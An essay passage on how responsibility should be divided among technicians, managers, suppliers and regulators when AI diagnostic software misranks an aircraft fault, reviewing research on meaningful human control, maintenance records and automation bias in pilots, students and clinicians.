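Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and claims that a manufacturer that can't predict how a learning machine will behave can be neither morally responsible nor liable. Separating the two kinds of responsibility removes much of the problem. In the careful version of the sensor case, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the technician must still explain the release and the organisation must explain its choice of test. If the flight was international, the passengers can also claim compensation from the airline under the Montreal Convention.

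Danaher agrees that compensation is the easier problem, because lawmakers can extend liability without fault or set up insurance funds. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on compensation alone, since a rich company can pay and carry on as before, and liability does nothing about a risky practice that has not yet provably harmed anyone.

The machine cannot make amends or be held accountable for what happened. Engineers can retrain it or switch it off, but as DeBardeleben notes, it has no career or professional standing to lose. Any deterrent has to work through the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben thinks this may matter little for a system that only reads and summarises data, but a great deal for one that can change settings by itself.

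Requiring an explanation also affects who can fairly be blamed next time. The first time a damaged wire keeps contact through ten gear cycles, the organisation can say that a reasonable test missed the fault through bad luck. Once it has investigated and explained the accident, it knows this can happen. If it then fails to consider a wiring check after repeated warnings, and the same fault injures someone else, bad luck is a much weaker excuse.

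In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) dispute the view that medical AI leaves responsibility where it was. They argue that systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect create responsibility gaps, and propose that the people involved voluntarily take some responsibility for harms that are not strictly their fault. For example, a supplier might apologise to the passengers, explain the ranking and pay to inspect the wiring on other aircraft with similar warnings. The passengers would probably prefer this to hearing that nobody was at fault. But after an accident, each company has a reason to wait for another to come forward, and a technician who is worried about their job may find it hardest to refuse responsibility.

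## The case for dividing responsibility before work starts

After an accident, the supplier, the maintenance organisation and the technician each have a reason to say little about their own part. Before the work starts, they have less reason to hold back because nobody knows yet which duty will matter. Advocates of dividing responsibility in advance would have them agree at that stage who checks what, what information they need and when they can stop the job.

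In the sensor case, one conversation might have shown the maintenance manager and the supplier that neither was checking whether the rankings were accurate.

Sharing accountability doesn't have to dilute it. Even if the manager must explain why a test with the gear stationary seemed good enough, the technician must still explain the decision to sign. Compensation is different because it is a fixed sum, so the more the supplier pays, the less the maintenance organisation owes.

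### What makes a duty fair

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) proposes four criteria for assigning a duty. The duty should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with their other duties. "Verify the ranking" is unclear because it doesn't specify a method. "Raise and lower the gear ten times after a third warning" is clear, but a technician can't do it without jacks, and it conflicts with an instruction to release four aircraft by morning.

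Porter and colleagues point out that having a duty is only one of the conditions for liability or blame. When something goes wrong, the person with the duty may have done the job well or had no real choice.

### Mapping who does what

In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) turn these ideas into diagrams built from statements of the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O". An actor is an AI-based system, a person or an institution. An occurrence is a decision, action or omission, marked with an asterisk if it belongs to the software. The diagrams also include resources, such as a training dataset or a warning on a screen.

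Each link between an actor and an occurrence is labelled with a kind of responsibility. The kinds are causal responsibility, liability and moral responsibility, plus role responsibility, which covers tasks, moral obligations and legal duties. Moral responsibility is split into whether the actor acted voluntarily and whether other people blame or praise the actor for it.

Software can have tasks and cause events, but it can't be liable or morally responsible. Other links show that one actor uses a resource, is subordinate to another actor, or acts in another's place.

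A team that includes engineers, users and lawyers begins the analysis by listing the actors, occurrences and resources, working back from daily operation to development. The team then goes through the diagram with a set of guidewords, asking whether each occurrence could be missing, insufficient, late, incorrect, duplicated or given to the wrong actor, and whether any actor has too much to do.

One of the paper's examples is a program its authors are developing for doctors who treat type 2 diabetes. It predicts whether a patient has a high or low risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, within six months. The doctor sees the prediction during a consultation and can disregard it. Staff at many clinics entered the training data over several years, and various companies wrote the software tools.

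When the team applied "insufficient" to the training data, they found that missing values could make the program perform badly for patients who resembled the missing cases, which might lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. They assigned the developer to check the data and compensate for the gaps where possible. They also found that someone needed to check the software tools for bugs.

But many of the remaining safeguards depended on the doctor, who was supposed to discuss the prediction with the patient, study the program's explanation and put clinical expertise first. Ryan and colleagues concluded that this might overload doctors and lengthen consultations, and that the program could increase the risk a doctor bears instead of reducing it. They worry that the doctor will become a "liability sink", the legal counterpart of a moral crumple zone.

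Discovering this before any patient is harmed is useful. But the team was analysing its own program, and it accepts that further validation would have to show that the method finds real problems and helps to fix them. Nobody has yet compared accident rates with and without such diagrams.

In the sensor case, a comparison of the rankings with what repair shops found was "missing" because nobody had that job. The built-in test was "insufficient."

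### Meaningful human control

A diagram can assign every task to someone and still leave nobody in control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions for avoiding this. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments agreed that humans should keep control but lacked a detailed account of what that meant. The paper adapts Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own.

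The first condition, tracking, requires a decision-making system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The system here includes the people and procedures around the software. To respond to those reasons, it must respond to the right facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly but had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. To track wolves, it would have to answer "wolf" for wolves and not for huskies across a wide range of backgrounds.

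Fault-ranking software trained on repair records could make a similar mistake. It may learn which part technicians usually replace instead of which part has failed, and would then rank the sensor first whether or not the wire was broken. Tracking also fails if the people and procedures do not account for a good reason for caution, such as a third warning in ten days.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving, where a driver too drunk to control the car is still responsible for an accident because the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

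Tracing can also lead to someone else. A pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system should check beforehand, or have someone else check, that it will let them do their job. But the pilot has to trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed in their duty, the responsibility may trace back to that person. Designers also should not make the pilot's check unduly difficult.

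A technician who reads only a ranked list of causes meets half of the tracing condition. They know that others will hold them responsible, because they sign the release. But they can't learn from the list how often the first cause is correct, which faults are missing from the training records, or what the built-in test can't detect.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses a similar case. Herbert, a personnel executive, rejects a job applicant on the advice of an accredited hiring program, with no way of knowing that the program is biased against Black women. He can explain why he trusted the program but not why it rejected her, so he is not directly responsible for the discrimination. The technician is in a better position than Herbert if jacks are available, because they can test the aircraft without knowing how the software reached its ranking.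 Without jacks or error rates, the technician's position is much closer to Herbert's.

The technician probably doesn't need to understand how the software works internally. Kozlovski notes that the framework leaves open, by design, how much understanding is enough, and quotes Santoni de Sio's later view that explainable software is neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps. For a release decision, a reliable error rate and a list of known weaknesses would often be more useful than an explanation of how the model weighed its inputs.

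The tracing condition requires only one suitable person, who need not be the technician. In the sensor case, there may have been no such person. The supplier's engineers understood the ranking but expected technicians to catch its mistakes, while the technician accepted responsibility without knowing the ranking's limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same failure with weapons, when programmers know a machine's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, and commanders feel responsible but overestimate the machine.

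Even a system that meets both conditions leaves some choices open, such as how many clean gear cycles are enough. Kozlovski argues that the framework has no good answer when the reasons don't clearly favour one option. In maintenance, a practical solution is to give one person the authority to set the number and require them to record why.

### The sensor case as a table

The two conditions are abstract, and *Meaningful human control* (2021), a follow-up on putting them into practice, noted that designers still lacked a general description of the properties a system would need. As a first step, the table below shows a division of responsibility that the parties in the sensor case could have agreed before the first warning. It includes a diagnostics manager, a post the organisation did not have.

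| Actor | Task | Information the actor needs | Power to stop the work | Must answer for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing technician | Repair the fault, confirm the repair, sign or refuse | Earlier warnings, all three causes, error rates, limits of the built-in test | Withhold the signature | Whether the checks justified the release |
| Diagnostics manager | Compare rankings with repair-shop findings and set the confirmation test | Results from the whole fleet, details of each software update | Suspend the ranking or require a gear test | Accepting a test with the gear stationary |
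| Accountable manager | Provide staff, jacks and hangar time | Planned and actual hours, refusals, postponed tests | Turn down work or delay an aircraft's release | Whether the technician had a real chance to test |
| Supplier | Train, update and monitor the ranking | Training records, error rates for each fault, customers' repair results | Withdraw a version or switch off a type of ranking | Undercounted wiring faults and missing warnings on the screen |
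| Aviation authority | Approve and oversee the procedures | How technicians use the ranking, incident reports, test evidence | Limit or suspend the organisation's approval | Approving procedures that ignored the ranking |
| Diagnostic system | Rank possible causes | Fault codes, aircraft history, past repairs | None | Nothing, because people and companies answer for it |

"Must answer for" means having to explain, which need not lead to blame.

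The middle columns are a check on the last one. If an actor must answer for something but lacks the information or power to influence it, the parties should either supply what is missing or give the duty to someone else. For example, if a gear test can't be done because there are no jacks, the accountable manager should answer for its absence. The technician would still have to explain signing without the test, unless the manager had formally accepted a different one.

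### Records for reconstructing an error

A division of duties is hard to enforce if nobody can establish what happened. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, recommends records that connect the identity of the system and model with what it perceived and decided, the actions that followed, any human intervention, and the history of updates and maintenance. For a fault ranking, the record should contain at least:

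- the version of the model and its settings, so that investigators can run the same software again
- the inputs, including fault codes, sensor readings and aircraft history, with a note of any missing data
- every alternative on the screen, in the order the technician saw them
- the confidence figure for each cause, and how often such figures had proved correct
- each test, the conditions, the number of repetitions and the result, including tests that found nothing
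- the technician's reasons for following or overruling the ranking, written before the release

Nobody had recorded the number of gear cycles in the Dash 8 accident, which shows why repetitions belong on this list. Reasons are even harder to recover later, because a technician who knows that the wire failed may struggle to remember how likely that seemed at the time.

Someone should also add the repair shop's finding. If the shop had tested the removed sensor within a few days and found no fault, the organisation could have called the aircraft back before the nose gear jammed.

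### JustDiag! and diagnosis with evidence

Software can produce part of this record. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to find the causes of failures in a large data centre. One program coordinates several specialised ones, which gather evidence and propose competing explanations. They break each explanation into claims they can check and label the evidence on each claim as supporting, contradicting or insufficient. An explanation's score is the number of supporting labels minus the number of contradicting ones across all its claims.

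In the sensor case, the sensor might gain a point because the fault code is for that part and lose one because it passes a bench test, leaving it at zero. Wiring might gain a point because the warning keeps clearing by itself. A claim that the signal drops out when the gear moves would add no points until someone tested it, but would stay on the record as missing evidence. The score ranks the explanations and is not a probability.

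JustDiag! can report a case as resolved, provisionally resolved, needing more evidence, or stalled because further progress looks unlikely. Even for a stalled case, it provides the best explanation so far, the remaining alternatives, the conflicts between them and the next checks to make.

Bi and colleagues compared JustDiag! with a simpler version that lacked these features, using 66 real incidents. With the features, the average score for the final answer rose from 51.0 to 57.7, and the score for the quality of the reasoning record rose from 44.0 to 50.5. JustDiag! completed a diagnosis in 62 cases, against 65 for the simpler version, and took about 7.6 minutes per case instead of 5.3.

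In one incident, a surge of connections coincided with signs of trouble in the storage system. The simpler version identified the disks as the cause and ended the investigation. JustDiag! identified an overloaded application as the most likely cause, kept two alternatives open and recommended a check to distinguish between them. A technician with a similar result for the landing gear would have a documented reason not to sign yet.

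The researchers also removed parts of the system in a small test on ten incidents. Without the links between findings and evidence, the answer score fell from 53.6 to 49.1, while the record score fell much further, from 53.8 to 35.4. A diagnosis can therefore look almost as good even when an investigator has little way to check it.

These results are encouraging but limited. Another language model did the scoring, using engineers' written accounts as the reference for the final answers. The record score also favors the kind of record that JustDiag! was built to produce. The incidents came from computers, which supply far more data than a chafed wire does. The experiment did not measure whether engineers made better decisions with the records, which matters because explanations can make people trust a wrong answer.

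### Do responsibility charts shift blame downward?

One objection to responsibility charts is that managers usually draw them and can assign the last and hardest check to the technician. The diabetes program shows that this can happen even when the people drawing the chart are trying to protect the user.

A fair chart also does not guarantee a fair outcome. Ryan and colleagues' other example is the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. The safety driver was distracted, but Uber had also deactivated an automatic braking system, done too little risk analysis and monitored its drivers poorly. The chart shows all these contributions, yet only the driver was criminally charged, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the family out of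 court.

In four studies with 1,801 participants, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people assigned more responsibility for a mistake to a person working with AI than to one working with another person. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of risks, cites research suggesting that human operators themselves take a disproportionate share of the blame for failures but spread the credit for successes across the team.

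However, these pressures exist without a chart too, and then the technician's only evidence is a signature. A chart agreed in advance lets the technician show that the confirmation test was someone else's decision. It protects technicians better if they help write it and can reject a duty that fails the criteria in Porter and colleagues, and if the authority keeps a copy that managers can't alter after an accident.

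### Can records become surveillance?

A log of every test and every disagreement with the software would also let an employer see which technicians work slowly or often overrule the ranking. If managers used it that way, technicians would learn to follow the first suggestion and write reasons that sounded safe. That would make the record less useful as evidence and might also make the diagnoses worse.

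*Physical AI* says that recordings should be used for investigation and to improve safety, not for unrestricted surveillance. It recommends collecting as little data as possible, limiting access to it, and keeping it only for a proportionate time. In a hangar, this could mean recording the diagnosis but not the technician's movements, and barring managers from using the log to judge individual productivity. Technicians should be able to read and correct their own entries, with the originals preserved.

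Some courts and prosecutors could still obtain the log despite such limits, so some technicians would still have reason to worry. But an incomplete record can hurt them too. A technician who asked for a gear test and was refused would want the log to show both the request and the refusal.

### Duties without power

The most serious objection is that a company can complete the table without changing how people work in the hangar. A technician may have a formal right to refuse but lack the time, data and protection to use it. *Physical AI* likewise says that human control requires more than having a supervisor present.

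Writing duties down can't give anyone the power to stop work, but the records can help show whether that power exists. Since the first part on the list is often the wrong one, a year with no refusals, extra tests or delayed departures would suggest that it doesn't. The authority could ask how often each of these happened, and whether the diagnostics manager has ever suspended the ranking.

The parties will also fail to foresee some duties. Ryan and colleagues accept that nobody can document every decision that might affect safety, and a software update can make an earlier division of duties obsolete. Someone therefore needs to be responsible for revising the table after each update, repeat fault or near miss. In the sensor case, the diagnostics manager would suit this job, provided the accountable manager has to respond in writing when a duty needs more staff or equipment.

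## Can technicians catch a wrong machine diagnosis?

Any division of responsibility in the sensor case depends on someone, usually the technician, noticing that the ranking is wrong. A technician's signature represents much more control over what happens next if technicians with enough time and equipment catch most wrong diagnoses. If they miss many even in those conditions, more of the blame should go to the people who relied on them as a safeguard. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have run experiments on whether people catch such errors, though mostly with pilots, doctors and students.

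### Automation bias, complacency and distrust

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking other evidence, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by replacing the sensor the system ranked first despite a resistance reading that indicated a wiring fault. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. A technician might notice a worn seal but leave it because the predictive software has raised no alert.

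Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that such errors count as automation bias only if the person had access to contradictory evidence. A technician who follows a wrong ranking when no available evidence contradicts it has simply received bad information. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. The sensor case is borderline by this definition. The warning kept clearing by itself, which hinted at a loose connection, but nothing the technician had seen ruled out the sensor.

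Complacency is closely related, and means monitoring a system too little because it usually works. Distrust is the opposite problem. People who have seen a system fail sometimes reject its advice even when that advice is better than their own judgement, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. A technician who ignores a good ranking and swaps the electronic unit out of habit has also made a mistake. Experiments need to measure how people treat right advice as well as wrong advice, because someone who rejected all advice would never follow a wrong diagnosis.

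Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish weak automation bias, in which people don't look at readily accessible evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know about the evidence but follow the machine anyway. They associate the weak form with negligence and the strong form with giving the machine unwarranted authority.

### A simulated engine fire

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) reports an early and much-cited flight simulator experiment that compared the decisions of pilots using different kinds of checklist. One engine appeared to be on fire, and an automated checklist wrongly advised the pilots to shut down the other. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75 per cent of the pilots with the automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice, compared with 25 per cent of those with a traditional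 checklist.

A quarter of the pilots using the traditional checklist, without automated advice, also chose the wrong engine, so the advice may account for about 50 of the 75 percentage points. But this was one simulated emergency in which pilots had to act quickly, and the figures don't measure how often people follow wrong advice in general.

### Wrong diagnoses in a simulated spacecraft

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments with tasks closer to fault-finding. Engineering students looked after the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When an alarm went off, they had to work out which of nine malfunctions had occurred, such as a blocked valve or a defective sensor, and order the right repair. They could click on tanks, flow meters and history graphs to see each reading for ten seconds. Two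 to four readings were enough to confirm most diagnoses. For the most complex faults, they also had to change a setting and watch the effect, much as a technician cycles the landing gear and watches the sensor.

The first experiment had 56 students in four groups of 14. One group worked without help, and the other three had a diagnostic aid that named the fault. For one of these three groups, the aid also listed the actions to take, and for another it carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. All the students had passed a test on the system, and the researchers had warned the aided groups to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

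While the aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row, the aided students made almost no wrong diagnoses, and the unaided students got about 91 per cent right. When the aid then named the wrong fault, 18 of the 42 students who had an aid accepted its diagnosis. Of the 14 unaided students, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Students did not follow the wrong diagnosis significantly more or less often when the aid did more of the work, although a study with groups of 14 could have missed a modest effect. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier simulator study of pilots in icing conditions, in which wrong advice did more damage when the system recommended a response as well as identifying the type of ice. It is therefore uncertain whether a list of possible causes is safer than an instruction to replace a part.

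More surprisingly, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Students who caught the error slowed down when a reading didn't fit, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right.

The second experiment tested whether seeing the aid fail would make people more careful. Half of the 88 new students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave all students either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference. Students who had seen an early failure slowly regained their trust in the aid, but kept checking almost everything.

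This time the researchers stopped the simulation straight after the wrong diagnosis and asked the students what they had seen. Of the 11 students who followed the diagnosis, six had skipped at least one of the necessary readings. The other five had looked at them all, but only one could report them correctly, and that student had followed the aid anyway. Three of the remaining four said the nitrogen flow was normal, although the reading they had opened showed it was well below normal. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

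In Jovchevski and colleagues' terms, the first six students showed weak automation bias and one showed the strong form. The other four fit neither description because they consulted the evidence but did not take it in. They are the hardest to blame. A technician who did the same would have performed the required check and could truthfully say so, and the log would show the check. A maintenance record should therefore include the value the technician read, not only a tick beside the test. Writing the value down and comparing it with the limit might also help the technician notice that it is wrong, though this experiment did not test that.

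### When a diagnosis is hard to check

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have traditionally seen automation bias as a problem of divided attention. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review comparing their studies with those from health care, found that the bias also occurs when people have only one task. Those tasks usually involved diagnosis rather than monitoring and were mentally demanding to verify. Fault-finding fits that description well, so a technician working on a single aircraft without distractions may still miss a wrong machine diagnosis.

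The review has weaknesses because its studies measured automation bias in very different ways, and few reported whether it was significant compared with a control group. Later evidence is mixed. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on software that warns of prescribing errors, participants missed errors when the software gave no alert and acted on alerts that were wrong, but making the task more complex or interrupting them had no effect on these mistakes. The spacecraft experiment modestly supports the review, since students made about 98 per cent of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91 per cent for the most complex.

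### Experiments on maintenance

Far fewer experiments concern maintenance, and the most relevant ones used students. In *Evaluating Technicians' Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance* (Shin, Rothrock and Prabhu, 2024), participants worked on a model of the circuit around a machine tool's proximity sensor. The model had nine parts: the sensor, a battery, a switch, a light bulb and five cables. Participants had to find the faulty parts with a multimeter and replace them. Fifteen people used an "AI" system that displayed the probability that each part was faulty, 15 used a fault tree, which is a fixed sequence of checks, and 15, who were recruited later, had no aid.

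| Measure (average) | AI system | Fault tree | No aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish, in seconds | 563 | 477 | 390 |
| Parts checked or replaced | 8.07 | 8.20 | 6.60 |
| Workload rating | 8.56 | 6.44 | 7.06 |

The people without an aid were the fastest, and significantly faster than those with the AI system. The differences in workload and unnecessary replacements were not significant. There were seven unnecessary replacements with the AI system, three with the fault tree and about nine without an aid.

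The AI system was not real, so these results do not show that AI slows down fault-finding. The researchers assigned its probabilities at random, but arranged them so that anyone who followed its suggestions without error would finish after eight attempts. Working through the parts in random order would also take eight attempts on average, so the ranking did not help. The experiment does suggest that people followed the ranking anyway, since they made almost exactly eight attempts, while people with no aid needed fewer than seven. None of the participants in the main experiment had relevant experience, and a technician who knew which parts tend to fail might have abandoned the ranking sooner.

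Shin and colleagues calculated that the AI system would be about eight seconds faster, and put less load on working memory, if it displayed only two options at a time. In the sensor case, that change would have hidden the wiring, which was third on the list. A shorter list can therefore take away the technician's best clue that the first suggestion may be wrong.

*An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe, 2021) tested whether people reject wrong diagnoses. In this University of Toronto experiment, 24 chemical engineering students judged whether a valve, pump or cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, malfunctioning slightly or failing. A decision aid gave an answer each time, and 8 of its 48 answers were wrong. The students had learned a procedure for working out the right answer from five sensor readings, so they could have caught every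 error.

Each student saw four versions of the screen. One showed only the answer, the sensor data and a table of probabilities. Another added a chart of how heavily the aid had weighted each reading. A third instead added the rules behind the answer, in the form "if this reading is above that limit, then the pump is failing", and the last added both. None of the additions significantly improved the students' ability to reject wrong answers, or changed their accuracy, trust, workload or speed.

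The experiment was too small to rule out a benefit. Each student saw two wrong answers on each version of the screen, so the researchers had only 48 chances per version to observe a correct rejection. The odds of rejecting a wrong answer were 30 to 43 per cent higher with the additional information, which could be a real improvement or chance. The researchers had also greatly simplified the model so that students could check it by hand.

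Research on people who maintain machines has been less direct. Luleå University of Technology's *AI-Human Collaboration for improved Situation Awareness in the maintenance domain* (2023) describes a Swedish project that ran from 2016 to 2020 and examined how people keep track of the changing condition of engineering systems. The project started from the premise that intelligent systems leave people with less to do but make their remaining interventions more critical. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, is similarly concerned that when automation fails on a highly computerised aircraft, mechanics will find it harder to identify the root cause without that automation. Both concerns suggest that technicians will have to catch errors under difficult conditions, but neither source measures how many they catch.

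People also make mistakes when they work unaided. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of how well language models recommend maintenance actions, nine people answered 40 questions about industrial equipment such as pumps and chillers for comparison, and got 45 per cent right. None of them answered 12 of the questions correctly, although the engineers who wrote the underlying rules had labelled all 12 as entry-level. If the nine people had made their mistakes independently, all of them would have missed the same question only about once in 200, so they evidently shared some wrong assumptions.

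### Professionals who receive wrong AI advice

Medicine has better evidence on experienced people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

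| Experience of the radiologist | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The researchers invented the AI system's suggestions, and its error rate was high, so the figures do not describe a working hospital.

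Training in AI is not a complete defence either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those who received the unaltered recommendations. The study had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

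Comparing results with and without AI assistance can change how they are interpreted. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes 260 voice consultations that 13 Spanish family doctors held with simulated patients. In some consultations an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses, and in the others it ran in the background, out of the doctor's sight. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their first three in 74.6 per cent of consultations when the assistant was visible and in 62.3 per cent when it was not.

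When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time, while doctors who could not see it did so 38.8 per cent of the time. The difference was not statistically significant. The doctor and the software would probably each have made many of these errors alone, because the patient's symptoms were misleading. The study was small, and one of its authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

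After an accident, investigators may assume that a technician who replaced a sound part deferred to the software if it had ranked that part first. But a technician with the same fault code and no ranking might have replaced the same part. To tell whether the ranking influenced the decision, investigators would need to know what technicians did with similar faults before the software was introduced, or what this technician suspected before seeing the ranking.

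Distrust can cause errors too. In the 2026 study *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians assessed images of the ear, saw an AI system's recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 of their initial errors after seeing the recommendation and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. In the 104 cases where they disagreed with the system and rejected its advice, they were right only 32 per cent of the time. These clinicians needed to know which recommendations to doubt, and an employer who told them to be more sceptical in general would probably have made their diagnoses worse.

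People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have judged a machine's diagnosis correctly. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI system. Their confidence rose with the system, even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one. A technician's sincere statement that they felt sure of a repair is therefore weak evidence that they had good grounds for it.

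### Whether explanations help

Many proposals for safer AI rely on explaining its output to the user. The Toronto students did not measurably benefit from explanations. Larger experiments suggest this is because explanations can make people follow advice more often without helping them tell good advice from bad.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives the clearest figures. Participants received advice from an AI system that was right 75 per cent of the time. The simplest screen showed only the system's overall advice, while the fullest added separate advice for each type of data and written explanations. With the fullest screen, participants followed correct advice more often (77.4 per cent of cases, compared with 67.8 per cent on the simplest) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4 per cent, compared with 43.8 per cent).

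Overall, the fuller screen improved decisions because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. In every 100 decisions, people followed about 7.2 more right suggestions and 2.1 more wrong ones. The fuller screen does more harm than good if following a wrong suggestion is more than about 3.4 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. If the advice were right 95 per cent of the time and people reacted in the same way, that threshold would rise to about 22 times. A jammed nose gear is probably more than 22 times as harmful as a wasted sensor.

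*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found the same problem among people with professional experience. It compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about teaching. Wrong suggestions from the AI system led both groups into error, whether or not it also showed written reasoning or highlighted text. When it showed only a label, the tutors were wrong in 66 per cent of the cases it had mislabelled, and the public in about 76 per cent.

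However, explanations clearly helped in a study of industrial workers. In *Explainable AI improves task performance* (Senoner and colleagues, 2024), workers in an electronics factory made 9,600 assessments of whether products were defective, and radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Some participants saw only the AI system's prediction, while others also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that had most influenced the prediction. The heatmaps improved performance by up to 7.7 percentage points.

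The difference probably arises because a heatmap shows workers where to check for a defect themselves, while a chart of weights only explains how the software reached its answer. For a landing-gear fault, the equivalent of a heatmap would be a note on which connector to move while watching the reading. Such guidance would help with a cracked component on a camera image or a loose connector, but no picture of the sensor would reveal a broken wire inside a harness.

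Warnings about particular recommendations may also work. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9). Because they received both together, the trial doesn't show which helped.

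The traffic light depends on the other models not making the same mistake. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) found that language models, like people, often follow incorrect advice from a diagnostic tool. Most of the models became less likely to follow the wrong advice when given suitable physical evidence from a well-known bearing dataset. Reorganising the measurements from a simulated chemical plant did not have the same benefit, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. A maintenance organisation that uses a second model as a check should therefore give it evidence that the first one lacked, and should test whether the two together perform better than the better one alone.

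### How many errors survive checking

Some invented figures show why the type of check matters so much. Suppose a diagnostic system makes 1,000 diagnoses and is right about 95 per cent of them, so 50 are wrong. Technicians check a share *c* of all the diagnoses, and each check has a probability *d* of revealing an error that is there. The number of errors left is:

50 × (1 − *c* × *d*)

Now suppose that in 40 of the 50 errors the fault codes pointed to the wrong part, as when a monitoring unit logs a sensor fault because of a broken wire. In the other 10, the codes pointed to the right part but the software misinterpreted them. A technician who rereads the codes can catch only those 10, so *d* is at most 20 per cent. A technician who measures the wiring while the gear moves has evidence that does not come from the codes. If that test reveals 45 of the 50 errors, *d* is 90 per cent.

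| Diagnoses checked | Errors left after rereading the codes | Errors left after an independent test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| 20% | 48 | 41 |
| 60% | 44 | 23 |
| 80% | 42 | 14 |
| All | 40 | 5 |

Independently testing one diagnosis in five removes almost as many errors as rereading the codes for every diagnosis. The built-in test in the sensor case had the same weakness as rereading the codes, because its evidence came from the same sensor circuit.

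The organisation can do better by choosing which diagnoses to test. If 200 of the 1,000 jobs involve warnings that come and go, and 30 of the 50 errors occur in those jobs, then testing all 200 catches 27 errors and leaves 23. Testing at random would take 600 tests to catch as many.

Checks also raise false doubts. If the independent test wrongly casts doubt on 2 per cent of correct diagnoses, testing everything would produce 19 false doubts alongside the 45 real ones, which most technicians would accept. But if the software improved until it was right 99.5 per cent of the time, there would be only five errors, and the same test would produce about 20 false doubts and only four or five real ones. Technicians would reasonably start to see the test as a waste of time. Managers might then drop it, even where the few remaining errors were dangerous.

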